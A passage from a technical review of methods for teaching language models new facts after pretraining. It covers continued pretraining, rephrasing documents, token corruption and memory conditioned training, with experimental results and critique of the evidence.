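Öncel and colleagues attribute the good results on older events to re-crawled pages. FineWeb keeps these pages because it removes duplicates only within each crawl. None of the runs excludes these pages, so the experiment cannot confirm the explanation.

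The crawls contain a lot of old text. Common Crawl, the public web archive behind FineWeb, reports that the overlap in content between its monthly crawls is near 1%, which is within the margin of error, but this measure counts only exact copies, so an old article with one changed line counts as new. Comparisons of the extracted text show far more repetition. *Olmo 3* (2025) first removed exact duplicates within each of 104 crawls, then removed another 43% of the documents by comparing across crawls. When Penedo and colleagues removed near-duplicates across crawls, the oldest crawls lost up to 90% of their text.

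Repetition on this scale doesn't always prevent forgetting. Li and colleagues also removed duplicates only within each month, yet their models became much worse at predicting old crawls unless the researchers deliberately replayed earlier data. For a model with 3 billion parameters, the average loss on older crawls was 0.082 higher than that of a model trained on all months together. Using data from earlier months for half of each update cut the difference to 0.007. The model retained facts better. On proper nouns in unchanged Wikipedia passages, the difference was 0.026 without replay and 0.017 with it. Re-crawled pages may therefore help a model retain facts that the web repeats, while it still loses much of the detail of old pages. Li and colleagues' updates also covered a decade, which leaves more time for forgetting than the sixteen months in Öncel and colleagues' corpus.

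The updated models may simply have become better at Daily Oracle's style of question, which would explain the gains without replay. This would fit the results on older events, where the gains came almost entirely from True/False questions. Two models got worse on the older four-option questions, although replayed facts should have helped with those too.

Replay is a reasonable but unproven explanation. Researchers could test it directly with OLMo 2 because its training data is public. They could remove every page already in that data from the update, train the model on the rest, and compare the result with training on an equally large corpus that keeps the old pages.

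### Data quality, learning rate and LoRA

Öncel and colleagues conclude that data quality matters more than quantity. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma did no better with the 40-billion-token corpus than with the 6-billion-token one, and OLMo2-1B scored only 0.02 higher with the larger one. Gemma improved little more after seven passes over the smaller corpus than after one. In the two models they tracked during training, scores leveled off within the first third of the run.

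These results support short runs on selected text, but they don't isolate the effect of quality because there was no comparison run on 6 billion tokens of lower-rated text. The early plateau may also be partly due to the test, since only about 1% of Daily Oracle's questions come from articles in the smaller corpus. An educational filter favors pages that explain a subject, so a developer who wants a model to know last month's company news should select for news instead.

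Öncel and colleagues trained Gemma at nine peak learning rates. Its Daily Oracle score was highest at about $3 \times 10^{-5}$ and fell below the original model's at $3 \times 10^{-4}$. But average accuracy on the thirteen general tasks was highest at $3 \times 10^{-4}$. The researchers suggest that large steps disrupt specific facts more easily than broadly distributed skills.

The tenfold difference is weak evidence about general skill. Nearly all of Gemma's gain came from two tests. Its score rose from 43% to 86% on the science test SciQ and from 38% to 62% on BoolQ. The other small models in the experiment started above 90% on SciQ, so Gemma was probably catching up with them on how to answer the questions. Its arithmetic score fell from 55% to 47%.

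The recommended peak learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-5}$ is also based only on results from Gemma. OLMo2-1B improved from 0.45 to 0.50 on Daily Oracle at $10^{-6}$ but dropped to 0.44 at $2.6 \times 10^{-5}$. Llama-3.2-1B did worse with each increase from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$. A developer with an unfamiliar model should start between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$, and try higher rates only if results on both the test questions and the control tests support it.

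LoRA nearly matched full training when the rank was high enough. On later events, Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.484 before the update, 0.540 after full training, 0.525 with LoRA at rank 128 and 0.534 at rank 256. LoRA saved memory but not time, because training still runs every sequence through the whole network.

### How heavily the model was pretrained

The models that gained least had generally been trained on the most text for their size. Öncel and colleagues call this saturation and measure it in training tokens per parameter. Without Llama-3.1-8B, the gains in the table fall steadily as this ratio rises. Across all six models, the rank correlation between the ratio and the gain is −0.63, which is not statistically significant. Llama-3.1-8B fits the pattern better if the measure is total training tokens, because it was trained on the most text. Six models from three families are too few to show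 which measure is right, or whether saturation is the cause at all. The families also differ in training data and design, and Llama-3.1-8B had less room to improve because it started with the highest scores.

Research on other kinds of training gives the idea some support. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took copies of OLMo-1B from different points in its pretraining and taught each one to follow instructions. The copy that had seen 3 trillion tokens scored more than 2% worse on several benchmarks than the copy that had seen 2.3 trillion. They did not find this decline in OLMo-7B at up to 3 trillion tokens. They also found that, in small models, random noise of a fixed size did more damage the longer pretraining had lasted. A heavily trained model may therefore need smaller training steps, which also teach it less. Token count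 isn't the only factor. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found that models learned more from later fine-tuning if their pretraining had used stronger weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small.

### Post-training and repeated updates

An update to a base model is useful only if it persists after post-training. Öncel and colleagues applied the same post-training to the original and updated versions of OLMo2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They first used supervised fine-tuning on instructions, then trained some versions further with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers.

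After fine-tuning, OLMo2-7B answered 57% of later True/False questions correctly with the update and 52% without it. On four-option questions, it scored 46% with the update and 44% without it. Llama's gain from the update depended on the learning rate. It was 2 points on True/False questions and 9 on four-option ones with a peak rate of $10^{-5}$, but only 0 and 4 points with $10^{-6}$. DPO then slightly raised the updated OLMo2-7B's scores and slightly lowered the updated Llama's. These results favor updating a model before post-training it, but they provide little evidence about updating one that has already been post-trained.

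Öncel and colleagues tested successive updates by training Llama-3.2-3B on three half-year portions of the data in turn. The final model scored 0.589 on events from the first half of 2025, compared with 0.507 for the original model and 0.591 for one trained on all the data at once. Its score on events before 2024 was the same as the original model's.

### From billions of tokens to a few hundred articles

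Many developers have far less text than this, perhaps a few hundred articles about their own industry, and the settings for web-scale training are unsuitable for such small collections. Li and colleagues used batches of about half a million tokens, which would divide a 6-billion-token corpus into more than 11,000 steps. At the average length of articles in Li and Goyal's Playground, 300 articles contain about 200,000 tokens. That is less than half of one batch, so the update would end before completing the first of the 500 warm-up steps. A small collection needs much smaller batches, a shorter warm-up and more passes over the text.

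A model seldom learns a fact from a single statement of it, even with suitable settings. Only a few of the hundreds of tokens in an article carry the new information, each training step is small, and later steps on other articles can undo the change. To measure how many repetitions a model needs, *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) planted invented facts in the pretraining text of models with 360 million parameters. Accuracy rose steeply up to about 300 exposures and leveled off near 1,000. A larger model that has already finished pretraining may need fewer. However, frequent repetition does not guarantee that a model will retain a fact. In *LMEnt* (2025), a model with 1 billion parameters learned some facts that appeared no more than ten times in its training text and forgot others that appeared over a thousand times.

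A web crawl supplies much of this repetition because many sites report the same major event in different words, but a company's 300 articles may mention each change only once. Training repeatedly on the same sentence is a poor substitute for varied wording. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compared training on repeated statements with training on varied examples of the same facts in two Qwen3 models. After training on repeated statements, the models scored 26 to 28 points higher under lenient grading than under strict grading, because many of their answers were only approximately right. Training on varied examples gave better strict scores on questions that required the model to apply a fact or combine it with others.

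Some developers prefer to leave recent facts to search. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a base model, describes training the model on broad factual knowledge and using search for rare and recent information. In its comparison on short factual questions, a smaller model with search did substantially better than a larger one without it. If the facts must be in the weights, the developer can create the missing variety by rewriting each article. *PASTA* (2026) used this approach to raise accuracy on questions about unfamiliar facts from 0.02 to as much as 0.82.

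## Rephrasing the documents before training

Rephrasing gives a model several wordings of the same fact. A language model writes new versions of each document, and the developer runs ordinary continued pretraining on these and the originals. The new versions may differ from the original by a few synonyms, or they may turn a news report into exam questions.

### Why the wording matters

The next-token loss rewards a model for predicting particular words after particular other words. Suppose an article contains the sentence "Anna Reid is the chief executive of Calder Foods", an invented company. Training on it raises

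$$P(\text{Calder Foods} \mid \text{Anna Reid is the chief executive of})$$

Training on the sentence "Anna Reid is the chief executive of Calder Foods" teaches a model to predict the company after the person's name. To answer a user who asks who runs Calder Foods, the model must give "Anna Reid" a high probability after text that names the company, and the loss for that sentence doesn't measure this probability. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues named the resulting failure the reversal curse, in which a model that learns "A is B" often can't infer "B is A". Adding a second sentence, "The chief executive of Calder Foods is Anna Reid", includes the missing probability in the loss.

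Besides failing on reversed questions, a model may continue an article's sentences perfectly and still fail when a question leads up to the fact in different words. *Enhancing LLM Knowledge Learning through Generalization* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that models that could predict the words carrying a fact after many different paraphrased contexts were also better at answering questions about it. This is only a correlation, but it is what we would expect if the explanation is right.

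Researchers were already using paraphrases to enlarge training sets for tasks such as classification before Allen-Zhu and Li studied factual recall in 2023. In an earlier part of *Physics of Language Models*, they probed models' internal representations and linked accurate recall to diverse training text. They trained fairly small models from scratch, as *PASTA* points out, so their result didn't settle what happens when a large pretrained model is updated.

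In *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023) trained three models with 7 billion parameters each on Wikipedia text about events in the United States between August and November 2023. GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of each passage, and the test had 910 multiple-choice questions with four options each.

| Model | Before training | After plain training | After training with ten paraphrases | Original model with search |
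|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.481 | 0.504 | 0.588 | 0.875 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.353 | 0.219 | 0.392 | 0.585 |
| Orca 2 7B | 0.456 | 0.511 | 0.566 | 0.876 |

Accuracy rose with the number of paraphrases in all three models, and the researchers proposed that new knowledge "must be repeated in numerous ways". Even with ten paraphrases, the models were still far less accurate than search. The comparison favors search somewhat, because each question came from a single passage that the search system could find.

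### One article in several forms

Later researchers have tried rewriting documents much more freely. This invented article could be a starting point: "Calder Foods closed its Leeds bakery on 3 March 2026. Anna Reid, the chief executive, blamed energy costs. The company is moving production to York."

| Form | Possible version |
|---|---|
| Same-length paraphrase | On 3 March 2026, Calder Foods shut the bakery it ran in Leeds. Its chief executive, Anna Reid, put the closure down to the cost of energy. York will take over production. |
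| Simple style | Calder Foods used to bake in Leeds. It stopped on 3 March 2026 because energy cost too much. Now it will bake in York. |
| Terse style | Calder Foods shuts Leeds bakery, 3 March 2026. CEO Reid blames energy costs. Production to York. |
| Question and answer | Where did Calder Foods decide to move production when it closed its Leeds bakery in March 2026? To York. |
| Text linking entities | Energy costs connect the two cities in Calder Foods' plans. Anna Reid gave them as the reason for closing the Leeds bakery, and York is taking over its production. |
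| Implications | A driver who used to collect bread from Calder Foods in Leeds would now have to go elsewhere. |
| Teacher's explanation | Notice that Calder Foods did not give up baking. It closed one site and is moving the work to another. |

A same-length paraphrase should keep every detail. It should also change the order as well as the words, because rewording alone does nothing about the reversal curse. *PASTA* therefore instructs the writing model to change word order and sentence order, and to switch between active and passive voice. Its instructions for questions are also worth copying. It forbids yes/no questions and requires each question to make sense without the article, so a question has to name the company and give a full date instead of "last week".

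Yang's (2026) dissertation, *Continually Self-Improving AI*, describes EntiGraph, the method that generates the text linking entities. A language model first lists the people, places and concepts in a document. It then receives the document again with two or three items from the list and writes about how they relate. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of entities. Ten entities give 45 pairs and 120 triples, which makes 165 different prompts, whereas paraphrasing would use the same prompt 165 times.

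The last two rows of the table come from *SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which uses a fixed set of seven prompts modeled on ways that people study. They ask for key concepts, a mind map, implications, probing questions with answers, a case study, a discussion between two readers, and a teacher's explanation. Each prompt produces about a seventh of the training text. The implications are closest to what an indirect question requires, since they apply the news to a situation that isn't in the article.

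### Up to 40 versions of 117 news articles

Abonizio and colleagues compared several of these forms on Llama-2-7B-chat. Besides plain paraphrases, they used four prompts that asked for a version simple enough for a toddler, one in the style of Wikipedia, one in terse and difficult language, and one in question-and-answer form. They added 1, 5, 10, 20 or 40 versions of each of their 117 articles to the originals and trained the model on the collection for two passes. A language model graded the answers to the 468 test questions.

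Training on the articles alone improved accuracy only modestly. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of rephrased versions, both for paraphrases and for the four-prompt set. With all four prompts, the model came within a few points of the original Llama when Llama was given the right article, and did about as well as a system that searched for the article.

Abonizio and colleagues conclude that several prompts work better than one, but the advantage of their four-prompt set seems to come mainly from the question-and-answer prompt. When they removed it, the three remaining styles did about as well as simple paraphrasing. Questions and answers alone beat those three styles. Writing for toddlers and experts seems to have added little.

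Generated training questions may resemble the test questions. GPT-4o wrote both the test, with four questions per article, and one set of training questions from the same articles. The researchers checked that no training question duplicated a test question, but differently worded questions can ask for the same detail. Removing the question prompt reduced accuracy much more when GPT-4o was the writer than when Llama was, which is consistent with such an overlap. A developer can reduce the risk by having a person or a different model write the test, and by reporting results from a run without generated questions.

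The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of varied wording from that of more training. With 40 versions of each article, one pass takes about 600 training steps, compared with 15 for the originals alone, and no run repeated the originals for that long. An experiment by Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues (2026) in *KItCAT* suggests that longer training would not have been enough. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on descriptions of 24 fictitious companies for up to 64 passes and kept the best checkpoint. With the original text, the loss on validation questions reached its lowest point within seven passes and then rose sharply. The best model trained on the original text alone answered 13.6% of the test questions correctly, while a model trained on about ten times as many versions answered 27.4% correctly.

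As Abonizio and colleagues added versions of the documents, average accuracy on their seven control tests first rose above the original model's and then tended to fall, although there was no clear decline when they added only paraphrases. The initial rise probably doesn't mean that the model became more capable. The tests are scored by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, which may suit a model fresh from next-token training better than one tuned for conversation. They also don't measure how well the model follows instructions, which training on rephrased text could also harm.

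### Paraphrases, questions and corrections in PASTA

*PASTA* combines training on paraphrases with two other kinds of training. It uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 128 Japanese articles on culture and entertainment, which date from May to July 2024, after the model's cutoff. Each article is about 500 characters or less. GPT-4.1-mini wrote 200 paraphrases and 50 question-answer pairs for each article in every round, or 25,600 paraphrases and 6,400 pairs per round.

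Each round has three stages. The model first trains on the paraphrases with the next-token loss, then undergoes supervised fine-tuning on the question-answer pairs. Finally, it answers the same questions, and DPO trains it to prefer the reference answers to its own. This last stage targets invented claims that the model adds to correct answers. For example, after the second stage, the model correctly named the three songs with which the singer Fujii Kaze topped a chart in Thailand, but it also invented a claim that one had stayed at number one for six weeks. After DPO, it gave only the three songs.

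In the first round, accuracy rose from 0.02 before training to 0.14 after training on the paraphrases, 0.38 after the questions and 0.67 after DPO. The last two figures are for questions the model had trained on. On newly written questions it scored 0.54, and its best result in seven rounds was 0.68. Leaving out any stage made the results much worse.

| Training in each round | Best accuracy on newly written questions |
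|---|---|
| Paraphrases, questions and DPO | 0.68 |
| Paraphrases and questions | 0.46 |
| Questions and DPO | 0.32 |
| Paraphrases and DPO | 0.30 |
| Questions only | 0.26 |

Each score comes from 100 sampled questions, so a gap smaller than about 0.13 could easily be due to chance. The gaps between the full method and the others are larger than that.

The paraphrases seem to help very little by themselves, but without them the other stages reached less than half the full score. A plausible explanation is that the paraphrases put the facts into the weights, while the questions and DPO teach the model to produce them on request. The later rounds fit this explanation. The questions written at the end of one round became the training questions of the next, so the effect of each new batch of paraphrases is visible before the model trained on those questions. No batch raised the score by more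 than 0.01, probably because the model had already learned what paraphrases could teach it.

The volume of questions made more difference. With 20 paraphrases per article instead of 200, the best score was 0.63, which is within the range of chance. With 5 questions instead of 50, it fell to 0.49. The headline figure of 0.82 came from using 500 questions per article, roughly one for every character. The new test questions came from the same writing model, instructions and articles as the training questions, so many probably resembled them. A score of 0.82 therefore shows that the model could answer almost anything GPT-4.1-mini was likely to ask about these articles, but people may ask different things.

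### Why the form of the task matters

In *Data Doping or True Intelligence?*, Jan, Ali and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of the training task by presenting the same facts in four formats. They collected 126 facts about seven events from 2024 or later, such as the Paris Olympics and the fall of the Assad regime in Syria. They fine-tuned five models separately on questions and answers, on sentences with a blank to fill, on translation from French to English, and on conversion into JSON, a structured data format. They tested the models on new questions that shared no wording with the training questions except necessary names.

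Jan and colleagues report that models retained 48% of the facts after training on question answering, 32% after filling blanks, 20% after conversion to JSON and 17% after translation. Most models had scored between 5 and 10% before training. A fact counts as retained if the model answered the test question correctly, so the figures measure learning, not the survival of older knowledge. The 48% is slightly too low, since the five models' published scores for question answering average 53%.

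The researchers attribute the difference to how deeply a task makes the model engage with the content, but the training loss provides a simpler explanation. In the translation task, the French sentence already contains the fact, so the model can predict the English version without storing anything. The same is true of the JSON task. A question leaves out the answer, so the model can lower its loss only by getting the answer from its weights. Some of the advantage must also come from practice with the test's format.

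Continued pretraining on documents lies somewhere between these cases. The model has to recall a word from its weights or guess it the first time it appears in an article, but can copy later mentions from earlier ones. An article that names York in its headline therefore gives the model little practice at recalling York further down. Rephrased versions that begin with different details also help with this, because each puts a different fact first, where the model can't copy it from earlier text.

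Jan and colleagues had people write 126 harder questions that required a model to apply a fact in a broader context. After training on questions and answers, the five models averaged about 24% on these, less than half their score on direct questions.

### Linking facts and mixing prompts

EntiGraph and SPA aim at this broader use of a text. Yang applied EntiGraph to 265 articles and short books totaling 1.3 million tokens, using GPT-4-Turbo to expand them to 455 million tokens, and then trained Llama 3 8B on the result. The model's accuracy on four-option comprehension questions, without access to the texts, rose from 39.5% to 56.2%. Training on the unaltered texts instead lowered its accuracy.

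Plain rephrasing fell behind EntiGraph. Yang stopped rephrasing at 38 million tokens because extra paraphrases were helping less and less, whereas EntiGraph's score kept rising by about the same amount each time the amount of text doubled. The test questions are about plots and an author's opinions, and the answers often depend on several parts of a book. A paraphrase only repeats the connections that the original makes explicit.

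For short factual passages, the form of the training text matters less. Tang and colleagues took 200 Wikipedia passages and had Qwen2.5-7B write up to 3,200 versions of each as its own training text. They used 120 million tokens for every method and tested the model with 974 questions.

| Training text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 31.3% |
| Versions from a writer trained by reinforcement learning (SEAL) | 74.2% |
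| Rephrasing | 86.9% |
| Questions and answers | 89.6% |
| Study strategies that the model devises for each passage (Active Reading) | 90.3% |
| Seven fixed prompts (SPA) | 91.3% |
| None, but with the passage in the prompt | 91.4% |

Simple rephrasing is only 4.4 points behind the best method here. SEAL's weak result is good evidence that variety matters apart from quantity. SEAL rewards the writing model when its text improves the trained model's answers. It led when there were only a few versions per passage, but its output became repetitive as more were added. Repetitive text compresses well, and a standard compression program could shrink SEAL's text about 19-fold, compared with 5-fold for the paraphrases and 4-fold for SPA. Variety isn't the only factor, though, because the questions and answers were more repetitive than the paraphrases and still produced a better score.

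A developer may not need all seven prompts either. At 22 million tokens, the full set scored 87.7%, while the implications and the searching questions alone scored 88.2%. The best selection depends on the test, though. On the articles and books that Yang used, the reduced set was slightly worse than the full one. SPA scored 57.0% there, about the same as EntiGraph, and did better than EntiGraph on a test whose questions each draw on several news articles.

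### Who writes the versions, and how many

The model being trained can write its own simple paraphrases. Abonizio and colleagues found no significant difference between paraphrases by GPT-4o and by Llama-2-7B, the model they were training. With the three writing styles, Llama's versions gave better results than GPT-4o's. Using the model's own text also keeps private documents in-house and makes the experiment cleaner, because a newer model may have been trained on text about the events and add details that the articles don't contain.

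Using a stronger model to write the training text helps more when the task calls for analysis. When Tang and colleagues compared writer models on the articles and books at 27 million tokens, SPA scored 55.5% with GPT-4o and 52.3% with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. For question-answer pairs, GPT-4-Turbo beat gpt-oss-120b by 5.5 points but cost about 50 times as much. More text can make up for a weaker writer model. When Yang replaced GPT-4-Turbo with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, scores were lower at every corpus size but rose at the same rate, and at 334 million tokens the trained 8B model passed GPT-4's closed-book score of 51.3%.

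No experiment has found a number of versions that suits every collection. Accuracy was still rising at 10 versions for Ovadia and colleagues and at 40 for Abonizio and colleagues, but additional versions eventually help less. In the Wikipedia experiment, going from 22 million tokens, or nearly 600 versions per passage, to more than five times as many added only 3.6 points. *PASTA* gained little or nothing between 20 and 200 paraphrases. For a small news collection, 10 to 20 versions is a reasonable start. The developer can then double the number for as long as the test score improves and the control scores don't fall.

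### Catching altered facts

Each rewritten version can introduce an error, which the model being trained learns as readily as the correct facts. Zhu and colleagues list this among the drawbacks of paraphrasing, along with its cost. The usual precaution is to give instructions to the model that does the rewriting. *PASTA* forbids it to change names, numbers or dates, and SPA tells it to keep strictly to the text.

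Instructions to the rephrasing model don't prevent every error. In one of *PASTA*'s published examples, the lineup of a music festival in Fukuoka "includes" four named acts, "among others". A paraphrase keeps the four names but drops "among others", so the festival seems to have only four acts. Similarly, the simple version of the Calder Foods article states as fact that the bakery closed because energy cost too much, when this was only Anna Reid's explanation. A program that compares names and numbers would miss both errors.

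For a manual check of EntiGraph's output, reported in Yang's dissertation, researchers read 150 randomly chosen sentences and judged 53% to be subjective statements, such as interpretations of a character's motives. The source supported 94.4% of the rest (confidence interval 88.9% to 98.6%), which leaves about one factual sentence in 18 unsupported. Some of the unsupported sentences may still be true, but this rate is too high for facts such as a company's prices or a change in the law.

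A program can reject any rephrased version that contains a number, date or name missing from the article. A second language model can then compare each remaining version with the original and look for lost qualifications, such as "among others", "plans to" or "according to". People need to read only a sample. Versions that draw implications need the closest attention because they are meant to go beyond the text. Errors that vary between versions are less dangerous than a mistake repeated in every version, because the correct statement will outnumber them.

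### Cheaper substitutes

KItCAT creates variety without a writing model. During training, it replaces a random share of the input tokens but still asks the model to predict the original next token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CAT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(s_t \mid \tilde{s}_1, \dots, \tilde{s}_{t-1})$$

Here $s_t$ is the true token and $\tilde{s}_1, \dots, \tilde{s}_{t-1}$ is the damaged text before it. The model might read "Calder Foods irrigation its Leeds" and have to predict "bakery". The damage changes with every pass, so the model can't rely on one exact string of words. Pulivarthi and colleagues tried four kinds of damage. The two simplest, random tokens and a special mask token, worked best on average.

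Mistral-7B-Instruct was tested on two technical manuals, the fictitious companies and a set of obscure Wikipedia facts. Average accuracy was 13.8% before training, 17.6% after plain training and 27.7% after training with random token replacements. Replacing 15 to 30% of the tokens generally worked best. On the companies, masking scored 27.6%, about the same as tenfold rephrasing, with an estimated 15% of the computation.

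That estimate is too favorable to KItCAT. It counts all 120 billion parameters of gpt-oss-120b, the model that generates the text, but as Tang and colleagues mention, this model uses only 5.1 billion for each token. With that correction, KItCAT still needs only about a quarter of the computation. Combining the methods gave higher accuracy than using either alone. Accuracy on the companies reached 43.4% with masking and paraphrases, and 53.1% with masking and EntiGraph.

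The gains depend heavily on the model. For Qwen3-14B, masking raised the average only from 17.8% to 19.9%, and for Llama-2-7B from 13.9% to 14.8%. Damaged input also keeps the original word order, so it gives the model no practice at predicting A from B. And when the damage alters a company's name, the model learns to predict the news after the wrong name, which might lead it to attach the new fact to other companies. Asking the model about similar, unaffected companies would show whether this happens.

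Zhu and colleagues propose changing a document's format but not its content, which removes the risk of altering facts. They combine this with sharpness-aware minimization, an optimizer designed to find weights where small changes raise the loss only slightly. They report gains from both, and further gains from adding paraphrases.

### When rephrasing is worth the cost

Rephrasing is hardest to justify when a search system can supply the facts. Search was far more accurate than training in Ovadia and colleagues' experiment, and Abonizio and colleagues needed many versions of the documents, including generated questions, to match it. Training can still add to what search provides, since Yang's EntiGraph-trained model scored 62.6% with search and the original model scored 60.4% with search, but 455 million tokens of synthetic text is a lot for a gain of 2 points. A large web crawl is also a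 poor candidate for rephrasing, because its wording is already varied.

Rephrasing makes the most sense when a small collection states each fact once and the facts have to be in the model's weights. Writing the versions then takes fairly little computation. Twenty versions of 300 articles come to about 4 million tokens. Pulivarthi and colleagues' formulas count two operations per parameter for generating a token and four for training on it with LoRA, so if a model writes its own paraphrases, writing them takes about half as much computation as one training pass. *PASTA*'s seven rounds of training took just over nine hours on a single H100 GPU. Checking the versions for errors and repairing any damage to other skills may well take more work.

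A developer should try token corruption first, since it needs no new text, and then add 10 to 20 checked paraphrases that change the order of the facts. Question-answer pairs are worth adding if people will mostly ask direct questions. EntiGraph or SPA makes more sense when answers depend on several facts. Most of the evidence for these methods comes from facts that were simply new to the model, such as a festival lineup or an invented company. Li and Goyal's Playground is a harder test for rephrasing because each new fact conflicts with an old one.

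## Memory conditioned training compared with plain training and rephrasing

Li and Goyal used the Playground to compare plain continued pretraining (CPT) on the articles, CPT with rephrased articles added, and their own method, memory conditioned training (MCT). In MCT, the model generates text about an entity from its existing knowledge, and the developer puts part of that text before every new article about that entity.

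### How a model can store a new fact and still give the old one

A language model's answer depends on the preceding text, so the same weights can produce conflicting answers to differently worded prompts. Li and Goyal illustrate this with H&M. Some of the pretraining text about the company might come from encyclopedia pages that mention the 2022 Russian invasion of Ukraine, and some from advertisements that mention shops such as the one in the Aviapark mall. Next-token training doesn't reconcile the two. The model learns to continue the first kind of text with the end of operations in Russia and the second with a final sale, and it continues a new prompt according to which kind the prompt resembles.

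Li and Goyal suspect that an update creates the same split. Training on news articles makes the model more likely to produce the new fact after text that resembles those articles. A question that more closely resembles the original training data may still lead to the old fact, even though the weights now contain the new one. If Li and Goyal are right, training needs to place the new fact after the kind of text that used to lead to the old one.

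### The procedure

The ideal text to put before each article would be real pretraining documents about the entity, but most developers don't publish their training data. MCT uses the model's own writing as a substitute. It has five steps:

1. Prompt the original model to write a Wikipedia-style article about each entity.
2. Cut this article into chunks that cover different parts of what the model knows.
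3. Before each training document about the entity, insert one of the chunks at random.
4. Train on the combined text, but count the loss only on the document's tokens.
5. At test time, have the updated model write down what it remembers about the question, then let it answer with that text in the prompt.

The last step is the recall step. It needs no special training, so a developer can use it with any model.

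For a chunk $m$ and a document with tokens $d_1, \dots, d_T$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MCT}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(d_t \mid m, d_1, \dots, d_{t-1})$$

Without $m$, this is the ordinary next-token loss on the document. Li and Goyal leave the chunk's own tokens out of the sum for two reasons. The model generated these tokens, so it already assigns them high probability and would learn little from them. A chunk may also state the old fact, and counting its tokens would train the model on the old and new facts in the same sequence. The chunk still influences training because the network processes it before predicting the document, so gradient descent changes how the model continues from text like the chunk.

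The recall step samples twice from the updated model $M$, given a question $q$:

$$r \sim P_M(\cdot \mid \text{recall prompt}, q), \qquad a \sim P_M(\cdot \mid r, q)$$

Here $r$ is the recalled text and $a$ is the answer.

### One entity from start to finish

The Volvo XC40 Recharge, which switched from over-the-air updates to Volvo's own operating system, can serve as an example. The training texts quoted here are invented to show the format. Suppose the model's article about the car splits into five chunks, on its history, design, battery, software and sales. The software chunk might include "Owners receive new features over the air, without visiting a dealer."

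Each article about the car, real or invented, is preceded by one chunk in its training sequence. The software chunk might come before an invented article that begins "Volvo is moving the XC40 Recharge to its own operating system, and drivers will need a USB drive to install updates." The chunk's sentence about over-the-air updates doesn't count toward the loss, but the model has to predict "USB drive" with that sentence in its context. Another invented article might follow the battery chunk, which has nothing to do with software.

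With random selection from five chunks, the chance that none of the five invented articles follows the software chunk is $0.8^5$, or about 33%, so for about a third of such entities the model would never see the old fact directly before the news that replaces it. Picking the chunk closest in subject to each article would be easy to try, but Li and Goyal tested only random selection.

At test time, the model receives four worked examples and a question about the car. It might first write that Volvo has moved the XC40 Recharge to its own operating system, then choose the option that agrees with that. If it writes about over-the-air updates instead, it will probably choose the old fact.

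MCT has two requirements that the Playground meets better than most real collections. First, the developer must know which entity each document is about. Li and Goyal knew this in advance because they generated the invented articles one entity at a time and found the real ones by searching for the entity's name. An ordinary news article may concern several companies, or none in particular. Second, the model must already be able to describe the entity. Li and Goyal selected for this by requiring a ROUGE-2 score above 0.1, a low threshold that still excludes obscure names. The model would have to make up the memory for a company founded after its training cutoff.

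### Results on the multiple-choice questions

Li and Goyal trained the base models Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 for one pass over the corpus at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, with 1% replay. Each batch had 16 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so the 55.7 million tokens come to about 1,700 training steps. For the rephrasing run, GPT-4o rewrote the invented articles in other styles, such as Reddit posts and podcast transcripts. They tested every model with and without the recall step.

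In the first test, the model has to pick the new fact over three distractors. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

| Training | Llama, direct answer | Llama, recall step | Mistral, direct answer | Mistral, recall step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2 | 21.9 | 16.1 | 26.4 |
| Plain CPT | 20.0 | 41.5 | 17.4 | 34.5 |
| Rephrasing | 25.7 | 41.1 | 37.8 | 58.9 |
| MCT | 30.1 | 60.7 | 28.4 | 71.0 |

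In the second test, the old fact replaces one of the distractors. Each cell shows the percentage of answers that chose the new fact, followed by the percentage that chose the old one.

| Training | Llama, direct answer | Llama, recall step | Mistral, direct answer | Mistral, recall step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 / 93.0 | 3.3 / 87.6 | 2.9 / 90.7 | 2.7 / 91.8 |
| Plain CPT | 5.7 / 83.6 | 17.3 / 67.2 | 4.3 / 84.3 | 4.2 / 88.3 |
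| Rephrasing | 8.5 / 80.0 | 19.7 / 66.1 | 28.8 / 50.8 | 40.4 / 41.4 |
| MCT | 7.6 / 83.9 | 45.1 / 45.4 | 8.7 / 79.3 | 34.5 / 57.8 |

With the recall step, MCT has the best score in three of the four comparisons, leading by at least 12 points in each. Each test has 1,000 questions, so luck in the choice of questions could produce a gap of only about 4 points between two methods. However, Li and Goyal report a single score for each method, so it is unclear how much the results would vary if they repeated the training.

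In the fourth comparison, which uses Mistral and includes the old fact among the options, rephrasing scores 5.9 points higher than MCT. The gap is wider among answers that gave either the old or the new fact, of which 49% gave the new one after rephrasing and 37% after MCT. But Mistral chose a distractor 18% of the time after rephrasing, compared with 8% after MCT.

It is unclear why rephrasing helped Mistral so much more than Llama. Li and Goyal say only that the two models improve in different ways. If their hypothesis is right, rephrasing should help because a Reddit post and a podcast transcript put the new fact after new kinds of text, but this applies equally to both models. The learning rate may have contributed, since Li and Goyal used one rate throughout, and a rate that suits one model or method may be worse for another. Padmanabhan and colleagues, who later trained on the same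 collection, tuned the rate for each model and chose values from $4 \times 10^{-6}$ for a Llama model to $1.5 \times 10^{-5}$ for Qwen3-8B.

None of the methods made the models give the new fact more often than the old one. MCT on Llama and rephrasing on Mistral came closest, with nearly equal shares. The questions did not include a date, which may partly explain this.

### The retrieval ceiling

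To see how high scores could go, Li and Goyal also gave the models passages from the corpus to read. They split the articles into 256-token chunks and retrieved five for each question, using the question and its four options as the query. Both models then chose the new fact over the distractors 93.0% of the time. With the old fact among the options, Llama scored 82.2% and Mistral 74.5%.

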